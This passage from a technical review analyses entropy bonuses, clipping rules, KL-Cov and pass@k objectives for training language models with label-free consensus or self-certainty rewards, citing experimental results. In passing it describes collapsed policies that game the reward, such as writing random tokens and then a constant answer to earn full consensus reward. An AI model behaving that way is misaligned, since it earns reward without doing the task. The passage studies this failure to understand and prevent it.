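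However, the usual bonus is computed over tokens, and the choice of answer contributes very little to token entropy. In the earlier example of a 400-token response, raising the entropy of every token by 0.01 nats would add 4 nats, more than the 3.5 gained by moving from complete agreement to 32-way disagreement. A model can therefore increase the bonus by varying its wording while its answers converge as fast as before.

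The collapsed SRT policy, which wrote random tokens and then one fixed answer, is nearly optimal under this combination. It earns the full consensus reward, and 400 random tokens add another 4.6 at $\alpha = 0.001$. In labelled training, writing random tokens fails on hard problems because the model has to reason its way to the right answer, and the noise destroys that reasoning. A constant answer needs no reasoning, so the main limit on the bonus disappears exactly when the consensus reward starts to fail.

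Token entropy can also rise before a voting run fails. *SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) tracked it during TTRL training on American contest problems. Entropy rose, spiked and then collapsed, while the voting reward saturated, responses shortened and accuracy dropped. Raising entropy further during the spike could only make the failure worse.

A bonus might still help if it acted only where the reasoning branches. Keeping several continuations open at those points would let the policy reach different answers. SPINE is the closest label-free test of this idea. For each response, it does the following:

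1. Compute the token entropy at every position and sort the values into 100 bins.
2. Choose the cut that best separates low from high values, using Otsu's method, which comes from image processing. The tokens above the cut are the "forking tokens".
3. Apply the GRPO update, with a majority-vote reward, only to those tokens. A KL penalty to the starting model applies there too.
4. Penalise forking tokens whose entropy lies outside a band. The top of the band is the median entropy of the forking tokens, and the bottom is one robust standard deviation lower.

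Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy was 35.3% with TTRL, 38.6% with the selective updates and 42.2% with the band added. The band's share of the gain is less certain than it looks, because on AIME 2025 it amounts to two more problems out of 30, and Wu and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout.

The band is also hardly an entropy bonus, because it reduces entropy on balance unless the penalty below its bottom edge has a much larger weight. It lowers the entropy of forking tokens above the median, which are half of them by definition, and raises it only for the smaller number below the bottom edge. The band moves with the policy, since the method recomputes it from current entropies. The result suggests that suppressing noisy tokens helps voting, which is almost the opposite of the argument for a bonus. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when the consensus is systematically wrong,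 controlling entropy can stabilise training but can't correct the consensus.

### What runs with correct answers have shown

The most careful studies of entropy bonuses used labelled data, so every rollout was checked against a known correct answer. They show how a bonus affects exploration, but give little evidence on whether it prevents collapse when the reward is unreliable.

Shen explains the weak results through the size of the response space. If the policy has nearly converged on the objective with a bonus, its shortfall in reward is at most a term that shrinks as training converges, plus a bias of

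$$\alpha \ln\frac{\text{number of possible responses}}{\text{number of optimal responses}}$$

For responses of 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\alpha = 0.002$, the numerator alone contributes 71 on a reward scale of 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless an enormous number of responses are optimal. Shen illustrates this with an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, where a plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

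Shen's method, AEnt, changes the bonus in two ways. It computes entropy only over the more probable tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. It also adjusts the coefficient during training to keep this clamped entropy within a range, 0.15 to 0.24 in one setting. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B |
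|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

After about 175 steps on the first model, GRPO's entropy was close to zero and its scores levelled off, while AEnt kept improving. The gains are modest, and Shen reports each method's checkpoint with the best average test score, which inflates all the results. The clamp may not work for the stated reason. As written, the formula drops only the least probable third of the vocabulary, which lowers the maximum entropy by 0.4 nats out of 11.5. In Shen's comparison, the adaptive coefficient did not improve accuracy over a constant one, but it kept responses shorter.

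Shen also proves that low entropy implies a small policy gradient, so a policy that has lost its entropy stops learning. This is a drawback when training on true answers, but it can protect a model trained without labels. For example, when a model was trained with SRT on 30 problems, its answers to them became nearly unanimous and it kept its accuracy. An entropy bonus that restored the gradient would also make the drift resume.

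SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, restricts the bonus more tightly. A first mask keeps only the smallest set of tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. A second keeps only the positions with the highest entropy in each response. Then, in place of a payment for more entropy, SIREN subtracts a penalty

$$\alpha\,(\bar{H} - H_0)^2$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the selected positions and $H_0$ is its value at the first step. The penalty grows on both sides of $H_0$, so noise no longer pays.

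With SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.1% accuracy on single responses across five benchmarks, compared with 44.5% with a plain entropy bonus and 44.2% with neither. The gain was larger when the answer was chosen by a vote over 8 or 32 responses, with 54.6% accuracy compared with 49.2% and 48.7%. A larger gain in voting accuracy would be useful in label-free training, where votes set the pseudo-labels, but this training used true answers to determine which variety to preserve.

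Most of the improvement seems to come from the fixed target. Using it without the masks gave 43.6% for single responses and 52.3% for votes. Using the masks without it gave 30.6% and 44.3%, since entropy grew out of control even at a coefficient of 0.0001. A plain bonus ten times as large was stable, which suggests that rewarding entropy only at the most uncertain positions can itself be destabilising.

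Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, asked which updates use up the entropy in the first place. Raising the probability of a sampled token lowers all the alternatives. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so positive advantages mostly make likely tokens likelier. Negative advantages mostly take probability away from them. To test this, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems using only tokens with one sign of advantage. They also tried an adaptive bonus, which switches on when entropy falls below its starting value, and a reweighting scheme that reduces the weight of positive advantages whenever entropy drops below 0.2:

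| Training | Final token entropy | Mathematics, single response | Mathematics, pass@64 | Code and instructions, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| No negative advantages | 0.01 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% |
| No positive advantages | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 18.7% |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

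The sign of the advantage clearly drives token entropy, but accuracy is much less sensitive. Entropy varied more than sixtyfold, while single-response accuracy in mathematics stayed within 3.4 points. The adaptive bonus and reweighting each gained about two points of coverage in mathematics but lost accuracy on tasks outside the training domain. On programming, the adaptive bonus reached 6.3% accuracy, about half of GRPO's 12.4%.

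Jin and colleagues also found that training made the model more confident in both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A positive bonus reduced this effect, and a negative one made it worse. This may be the best argument for adding a bonus to a confidence reward, which relies on the model being more confident in right responses than in wrong ones, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

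Hao and colleagues add that whether an update raises or lowers entropy at a position depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy there. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39, so rewarding the 0.7 token lowers entropy and rewarding a 0.1 token raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects.

This helps explain why label-free rewards narrow the output so reliably. In labelled training, an unlikely step in a correct solution earns a positive advantage, which raises entropy. A confidence reward gives positive advantages to rollouts made of likely tokens, so these entropy-raising cases should be rare. Voting is more mixed, but reducing positive advantages there would still leave the penalties on minority answers, so token entropy might stay high while those answers disappeared.

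### Spreading answers across prompts

None of these bonuses compares one prompt with another, although giving the same answer to every prompt is the worst failure of a consensus reward. An older idea from classification does make that comparison. If $q_x(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ on prompt $x$ and $\bar{q}$ is the average of these shares over $n$ prompts, information maximisation raises

$$I = H(\bar{q}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x H(q_x)$$

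The first term keeps predictions varied over the whole set, and the second makes each prediction confident, as an entropy reward does. A policy that always answers "1" scores zero on both terms. A policy that gives a different confident answer to each of 16 prompts scores $\ln 16 = 2.77$, the maximum for 16 prompts.

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) uses this idea to adapt a classifier to a new kind of unlabelled data when the original training data is no longer available. Its method, SHOT, starts from the trained model and adjusts it to make each prediction more confident while spreading the predictions across the classes. The idea suits this setting because the list of classes is fixed and the new data can reasonably be expected to contain all of them.

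The same quantity could serve as a reward for language models. Differentiating $I$ shows that each rollout should earn

$$\log\frac{q_x(a)}{\bar{q}(a)}$$

In a batch like SRT's, with 16 prompts and 32 rollouts each, an answer that occurs on only one prompt earns 2.77, whether one rollout gives it or all 32 do. An answer given by every rollout on every prompt earns 0. With a weight of 0.1, the constant answer would earn 0.28 less reward, compared with 0.008 less under the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.001$. The term would reduce the reward only slightly when two problems happen to share an answer, and it would hardly slow agreement within a prompt.

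An entropy bonus on answers across prompts would not correct wrong majorities that differ between prompts. A policy could also earn both this bonus and the consensus reward by copying the first number in each question. On yes-or-no questions, the bonus would push answers toward an even split even if most of the true answers are "no". Code and open-ended writing have no short answers to count when computing the bonus.

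A short literature search found no label-free reinforcement learning method for language models that uses the cross-prompt term, though it may have missed some. Related work applies mutual information, the quantity $I$ above, to other pairs of variables. *UpSkill* (2026) conditions the policy on one of several numbered "skills" and rewards tokens that are more probable under the chosen skill than on average over all skills. This encourages responses to the same prompt to differ between skills, so a model would still score well if it gave every prompt the same answer but reasoned in a different style for each skill. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) uses mutual information to teach a model to follow written principles without preference labels.

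*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closest to comparing prompts, although it searches for a set of labels instead of rewarding rollouts. It scores each label by how well the model can predict it from the labels of all the other examples. That score alone allows degenerate solutions, so the method also checks that the labels are logically consistent with one another.

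## Clipping and other limits on a single update

Clipping changes the reward term of the training objective, whereas an entropy bonus and a KL penalty each add a term. With clipping, the objective stops improving once a token's probability has moved more than a set ratio away from its value when the policy generated the rollouts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which GRPO adapts, introduced this rule.

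### The clipped objective

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the current rollouts, and let $w = \pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ be the ratio of a sampled token's current probability to its old one. If the token's rollout has advantage $A$, the trainer maximises

$$\min\big(w A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any $w$ outside the two limits with the nearer limit. When $A$ is positive, raising the token's probability pays until $w$ reaches $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Beyond that the second expression is smaller and constant, so the gradient is zero. When $A$ is negative, the downward push stops once $w$ falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the first expression is smaller and the gradient stays on, so clipping never blocks a correction.

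On the first update after sampling, $w$ is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts, which is common because rollouts take a lot of compute. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that more updates per batch made token entropy collapse faster and generally lowered test accuracy. Even with clipping, a token's probability can move past the limit, because updates driven by other tokens also change it through the shared parameters.

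Clipping also doesn't bound the total drift over a training run. After each batch, the trainer samples new rollouts, the updated policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and every ratio returns to 1. If a token starts at probability 0.01 and its ratio reaches a limit of 1.2 on every batch, its probability passes 0.5 after 22 batches, and training runs last for hundreds. Clipping has no fixed reference, unlike a KL penalty to a frozen model. Like a KL penalty with a moving reference, it can slow sharpening but not stop it.

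### Why equal limits favour likely tokens

The usual setting is $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in both directions. *DAPO* (2025), the ByteDance and Tsinghua University paper from which the SRT experiments took their DAPO problems, shows how this setting affects two tokens with positive advantages. A token with probability 0.01 gets no further push above 0.012. Clipping can't limit a token with probability 0.9, because it would apply only at 1.08, so that token can rise to 0.999 in a single batch. The odds of the first token grow by a factor of 1.2 and those of the second by a factor of 111.

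| Probability when sampled | Push up stops at, ε = 0.2 | Push up stops at, ε = 0.28 | Push down stops at, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | never | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | never | never | 0.72 |

DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, since a looser lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero. A token with probability 0.01 can now pass 0.5 after 16 batches. Clip-Higher raised token entropy when ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B with known correct answers. The full recipe raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 30% to 50%, but Clip-Higher accounted only for the step from 36% to 38%, less than one problem out of 30.

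*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains how clipping affects entropy. Most next-token distributions have one dominant token. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 0.99 before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. A dominant token's probability can hardly change by 20% in one batch, so nearly all the tokens that reach either limit are rare ones. The upper limit stops rare tokens from becoming more likely, which lowers entropy, and the lower limit stops them from becoming less likely, which raises it.

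When Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards with both clipping limits at 0.2, token entropy still fell in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In a test of single updates with true rewards, the upper limit lowered entropy by nearly three times as much as the lower limit raised it. Clipping therefore narrows the policy even when the reward is uninformative, which matters for label-free runs whose votes no longer indicate which answers are correct.

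When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with true answers, removing the upper limit raised its average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while single-response accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and single-response accuracy to 35.6%. These figures are averages over three training runs, more than most papers in this literature report.

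### The same limits under a consensus reward

In training with labelled answers, a rare token with a positive advantage comes from a correct response, so letting its probability rise faster helps exploration. Under a consensus reward, such a token comes from a response that ends in the majority answer. A higher upper clipping limit therefore helps rare ways of reaching the majority answer but not dissenting responses, whose advantages are negative.

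Suppose 10% of responses to a prompt begin with an unusual first step that always leads to the majority answer, and the other 90% reach that answer half the time. The majority answer starts with a 55% share. If the unusual step reaches the upper limit on every batch:

| Batches | Share of the unusual step, ε = 0.2 | Share of the unusual step, ε = 0.28 | Majority answer, ε = 0.2 | Majority answer, ε = 0.28 |
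|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 67% |
| 9 | 52% | 92% | 76% | 96% |

After five batches, the entropy at the first step has risen from 0.33 to 0.56 nats with the standard limit and to 0.64 with the wider one. The final answers are converging faster with the wider limit, so its higher token entropy would mislead anyone using it to measure diversity. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a constructed example of the same mismatch in labelled training, where token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while the entropy over solution strategies drops from 2.77 to 2.14.

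*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues more generally that a policy becomes more peaked when its more likely responses earn higher rewards, which tends to happen with label-free rewards.

The exception is when a minority answer wins a vote by chance. Its rare tokens then earn positive advantages, and the wider limit lets their probabilities rise faster. In a close vote, this helps the minority answer equally whether it is right or wrong.

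The lower clipping limit is the one that matters for dissenting responses. If a dissenting answer depends on a token with probability 0.02 and training pushes that token to the limit in five successive batches, its probability falls to 0.0066 with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$ and to 0.012 with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.1$. A tighter lower limit would slow the loss but not stop it. The limit also applies only to sampled tokens, so it can't protect an answer that is missing from the batch. The effect under plain voting remains a prediction. Park and colleagues tested only true and random rewards.

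### Restraining the few tokens that matter most

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, chose which tokens to restrain by their effect on entropy. They show that, for a small step, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $a$ ranges over possible next tokens. Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and unlikely ones have low advantages. Each sampled token then gets a score, its log-probability minus the batch average, multiplied by its advantage minus the batch average.

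The scores are very uneven. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.2% averaged 3.1 and the top 0.02% averaged 5.7. Two methods act on this extreme group:

- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those that score between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the gradient.
- KL-Cov ranks all tokens and adds a penalty, with a coefficient of 1, on the top 0.2% (0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model). The penalty measures the change since the rollouts, so it is another limit on the step and not an anchor.

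Cui and colleagues mostly describe the danger as likely tokens with high advantages. The arithmetic suggests that the extreme scores come from somewhere else. Take a group of eight where seven rollouts agree, and let the batch average be 0 for the advantage and −0.4 for the log-probability:

| Token's probability | Score in an agreeing rollout | Score in the dissenting rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.15 | −1.03 |
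| 0.01 | −1.59 | +11.1 |

A log-probability can't exceed zero, so in this example a likely token can score at most 1.06, even with the largest possible advantage for a group of eight. The extreme scores must belong to unlikely tokens in rollouts that earned less than average. Under a consensus reward, those are the rollouts that disagree with the majority, so in principle these methods suit label-free training better than a wider upper limit does. The protection is limited, though, because Clip-Cov affects very few tokens. KL-Cov, in the published pseudo-code, drops ordinary clipping, and its penalty balances an advantage of −2.65 only after the token has lost 62% of its probability.

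When trained with true answers, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both beat Clip-Higher. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.6% with GRPO, 38.8% with Clip-Higher, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.8%, 47.2%, 50.3% and 52.2%, in the same order. KL-Cov kept token entropy at more than ten times GRPO's level, while Clip-Higher became unstable late in training. In *Taming Extreme Tokens*, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the hard selection with a smooth weighting that gives a token less weight as its score becomes more extreme. They report better accuracy than GRPO and steadier entropy.

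Results from longer runs are less encouraging. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov and true answers fell from 60.8% accuracy on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its responses ran to the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer. Once nearly every rollout failed, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Another method in the same comparison drove entropy close to zero early and still kept 71.0% accuracy, so high token entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable run.

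### KL-Cov in label-free training

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, brought KL-Cov into training without labels and combined it with two rewards. For each group of seven rollouts, the method does the following:

1. Give each rollout a voting reward equal to the share of readable answers that match its own, so a minority answer earns something. A small bonus for putting the answer in the expected format joins this reward.
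2. Give each rollout a self-certainty reward, as in Intuitor.
3. Normalise the two rewards separately within the group and average them to get the advantage.
4. Update with the clipped GRPO objective, except on the 2% of tokens with the highest covariance scores, where a penalty of $0.05\,|\log w|$ replaces clipping.

A KL penalty to the frozen starting model, with a coefficient of 0.005, applies throughout, including in the baseline runs.

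Step 1 penalises a runner-up slightly less than an ordinary vote does. If four rollouts give answer A, two give B and one gives C, the normalised voting rewards are +0.84, −0.84 and −1.67. An ordinary vote would give +0.87 to A and −1.15 to both others. Voting alone would stop updating the model once all rollouts agree, but the self-certainty reward continues to update it because confidence still differs among those rollouts.

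When Joarder and colleagues normalised the self-certainty and voting rewards separately, accuracy at step 280 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 67.2%. When they added the raw rewards first and normalised the sum, accuracy was 46.5%, and self-certainty's gradient was 10 to 20 times larger than voting's.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 base models on MATH problems without their answers and compared the method with Intuitor, voting alone and GRPO with true answers. Each update used 882 rollouts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, peak accuracy and accuracy at the end of training were:

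| Reward | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, end | MATH500, peak | MATH500, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 74.9% | 73.2% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Self-certainty only | 72.9% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| Voting only | 75.0% | 0.0% | 55.6% | 1.4% |
| Both, without KL-Cov | 73.2% | 1.1% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Both, with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 64.9% | 55.0% | 50.6% |

Each run trained for 340 steps, except the voting-only run, which stopped at 280. Training on self-certainty alone produced a template of about 100 tokens that repeated "Step 1" and never reached an answer. Training on voting alone produced longer and longer responses with rising token entropy, and their extracted answers mostly matched each other. Combining the rewards discourages both failures, because a response without an answer gets no voting reward and rambling text lowers self-certainty. The combination lasted longer than either reward alone,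 but without KL-Cov its GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

These results suggest that KL-Cov may be decisive for this model, but the other evidence for it is weaker. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the two rewards without KL-Cov, it did not collapse on GSM8K within 340 steps and ended at 80.4%, against 80.1% with KL-Cov. On MATH500, however, it scored 47.4% without KL-Cov and 62.2% with it. With self-certainty as the only reward, GSM8K accuracy at step 160 was 46.2% with KL-Cov and 22.4% without it, but even with KL-Cov it fell below 1% after step 200. Joarder and colleagues report no run that uses KL-Cov with voting as the only reward, so its effect on the consensus reward alone is unknown.

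The strength of the penalty also made almost no difference. Coefficients of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 all gave stable accuracy through step 280, which Joarder and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But if the code matches the published loss, the penalty can hardly have kept those runs stable. For a token with an advantage of −1, a coefficient of 0.05 balances the downward push only after the token has lost 95% of its probability, whereas ordinary clipping would have stopped the push at a 20% loss. At 0.0005 the penalty is negligible. The stability could come from removing clipping on the selected tokens, or from chance, since each configuration had a single run. The share of tokens selected, 2%, is also 10 to 100 times what Cui and colleagues used.

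Joarder and colleagues extended the test to two more models. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 240 steps and ended at 91.5% on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% when trained on true answers, while Intuitor fell to zero from step 100. Coverage also held up fairly well, with pass@16 on MATH500 falling from 90.2% at step 40 to 88.2% at the end, compared with a fall from 91.6% to 90.6% with true answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained for 200 steps and kept 96% to 98% of its peak, while Intuitor kept about 81%. Neither model had a run without KL-Cov for comparison.

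The paper's title claims collapse resistance, but its limitations section rules out "universal immunity". The longest runs went to 340 steps, about 2.5 times as long as voting alone lasted in the same setup, but less than a tenth as long as the labelled Clip-Cov run went before failing. Within those steps, the smallest model lost 11% of its peak GSM8K accuracy, compared with 2% when trained on true answers, so accuracy may still be declining slowly.

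## Rewarding pass-at-k instead of single answers

Clipping rules and penalties restrain the policy but leave the reward unchanged. Another approach is to change what earns the reward. If a user can check several attempts and keep the one that works, the policy only needs to succeed once in $k$ tries, so the trainer can maximise pass@k directly. With $p$ for the accuracy of one attempt, the objective $J_k(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$ has the slope

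$$J_k'(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The ordinary reward has a slope of 1 everywhere. The slope of pass@4 is 2.9 at $p=0.1$, 0.26 at $p=0.6$ and 0.004 at $p=0.9$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.25 to pass@4, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.0015. Once at least one of the four attempts almost always succeeds, making the others succeed too adds very little reward.

On any single question, the objective is still highest at $p=1$. Variety helps when the policy can't tell which approach will work. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of similar-looking problems and method B solves the other 40%. The ordinary reward favours always using A, which gives 60% for both pass@1 and pass@4. The best policy for pass@4 uses A 53% of the time and B 47%, which raises pass@4 to 94% but lowers pass@1 to 51%.

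### Estimating the gradient from a group of rollouts

By the chain rule, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The trainer doesn't know $p$, however, and has only $n$ rollouts, of which $c$ are right. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average over every possible subset of $k$ rollouts from the group, which gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k:

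$$\rho(n,c,k) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

PKPO gives each right rollout a gradient weight of $k/n$ and each wrong one a weight of $\frac{k}{n}\,\rho(n-1,\,c,\,k-1)$. A wrong rollout gets some weight because the other rollouts in its subset may include a right one. With 16 rollouts and $k=4$, one right rollout gets 0.25 and the 15 wrong ones get 0.05 each. With eight right, the weights are 0.25 and 0.23. With 13 or more right, the weights are equal, so the gradient no longer favours the right rollouts.

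In their language-model runs, Walder and Karkhanis subtract a baseline, which is the best reward among the other $k-1$ members of each subset. A right rollout then earns reward only in subsets where every other member is wrong, and a wrong rollout earns 0. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that these advantages are never negative, so their average is above zero, which adds noise to the gradient. Their fix, MaxPO, compares two averages for each rollout $i$:

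$$A_i = u_i - v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the average best reward over subsets of size $k$ that contain rollout $i$, and $v_i$ is the same average over subsets that leave it out. These advantages sum to zero in every group. The method also works for max@k, the version of pass@k for rewards that aren't just 0 or 1.

The table compares the advantages for a group of 16 with $k=4$, putting PKPO and MaxPO on the same scale:

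| Right rollouts, of 16 | Ordinary reward (RLOO), right / wrong | PKPO, right / wrong | MaxPO, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 / −0.07 | +1.00 / 0 | +1.00 / −0.07 |
| 8 | +0.53 / −0.53 | +0.12 / 0 | +0.05 / −0.05 |
| 12 | +0.27 / −0.80 | +0.009 / 0 | +0.0007 / −0.002 |

For right-or-wrong rewards, MaxPO's advantages are the ordinary ones multiplied by a factor that shrinks as more rollouts succeed. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows more generally that, for large groups, methods that reshape advantages to favour pass@k maximise some function of $p$. The pass@k functions it analyses all increase with $p$, so they have the same optimum as the ordinary reward and can differ only in how training reaches it.

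### Results with correct answers

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, open models from Google and Meta, with 16 rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. They tested the models on MATH and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For comparison, they tuned an entropy bonus for each model and task and reported the best setting.

| Model and test | pass@1, ordinary reward | pass@1, trained for k = 8 | pass@16, ordinary reward | pass@16, entropy bonus | pass@16, trained for k = 8 |
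|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 79.3% |

Training for $k=8$ raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. The loss in pass@1 seems avoidable. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$, pass@1 matched ordinary training and pass@k was higher for every larger $k$.

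The biggest gains came on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning tasks, on the easier puzzles where ordinary training stalled. For Gemma2-9B, training with $k=8$ instead of the ordinary reward raised the share of training puzzles solved at least once from 12% to 84%. On held-out puzzles, pass@1 rose from 2% to 27% and pass@16 from 8% to 45%. Llama3.1-8B improved by similar amounts.

MaxPO improved on PKPO for large numbers of attempts. Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with $k=2$ and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. MaxPO's average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than PKPO's on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO was competitive when the model had only a few attempts. At the end of training the Llama model, a proxy for gradient noise was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO.

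The benefit also depends on the task. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) used max@k training as a baseline in *Vector Policy Optimization*. On text mazes where collecting one kind of item means missing another, a GRPO-trained model scored 0.43 with both its best of three attempts and its best of 30, while the max@k model scored 0.53 and 0.58, respectively. On a five-step reasoning benchmark, both methods scored 0.24 with the best of 30 attempts.

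### Problems that the model never solves

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether pass@k training helps on much harder problems. They trained with PKPO's weights on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Raising $k$ consistently lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

They give two reasons. First, a problem with $p=0$ has a pass@k of zero for every $k$, so a group in which every rollout fails produces no update whatever the objective. Second, when a group contains a correct rollout, pass@k gives some of the credit to the incorrect ones, which narrows the difference between correct and incorrect rollouts.

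The second reason is less convincing. With one success in 16 rollouts, the difference in weight between right and wrong answers grows from 0.06 at $k=1$ to 0.27 at $k=8$. It is smaller at $k=8$ than at $k=1$ only when three or more rollouts succeed, which should be rare on these problems. The first reason probably explains why rewarding pass-at-k didn't help, but not why larger $k$ did worse.

It may also explain why the ARC-AGI-1 results were so different. The models there occasionally succeeded from the start, and pass@k multiplies the gradient from a rare success by nearly $k$. In Qu and colleagues' runs, the improvement came from adding the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt, which requires more information than an answer label.

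### Replacing the correct answer with a vote

None of these works trains on the model's own votes, so the effect of pass@k with a consensus reward has to be inferred by calculation. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. If the majority answer is the label, the objective becomes $1-(1-q)^k$, which is still highest at $q=1$. A policy that gives the same answer to every prompt therefore earns the full reward, as it does under ordinary voting.

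The pass-at-k objective also loses its original justification when rollouts are rewarded for agreeing with a majority. One correct answer in four is useful because a checker can pick it out, but one rollout in four that agrees with the majority has no such use.

Pass@k would also give more weight to prompts with scattered votes. With $k=4$, a prompt whose leading answer has 10% of the votes gets 11 times the weight of one whose leading answer has 60%. Xu and colleagues found with TTRL that pseudo-labels are least reliable when votes are scattered, so pass@k would strengthen the updates most likely to be wrong.

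### How fast minority answers disappear

The main potential benefit is a slower decline. To estimate it, take a single prompt where the same answer wins every vote, and let one adjustable number $z$ set its share through $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If training follows the gradient of $J$ continuously, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = J'(q)\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Let $m = 1-q$ be the share of all other answers. When $m$ is small, the ordinary reward gives $dm/dt \approx -m^2$, and pass@k gives $dm/dt \approx -k\,m^{k+1}$. The solutions for large $t$ are

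$$m \approx \frac{1}{t} \quad \text{(ordinary reward)}, \qquad m \approx (k^2 t)^{-1/k} \quad \text{(pass@k)}$$

At $t = 10{,}000$ and $k=4$, the other answers have a share of 0.0001 under the ordinary reward and 0.05 under pass@4. Solving the full equation shows where the delay occurs:

| Majority share rises from | Time, ordinary reward | Time, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 12 | 6 |
| 40% to 90% | 15 | 840 |
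| 90% to 99% | 95 | 6.4 million |

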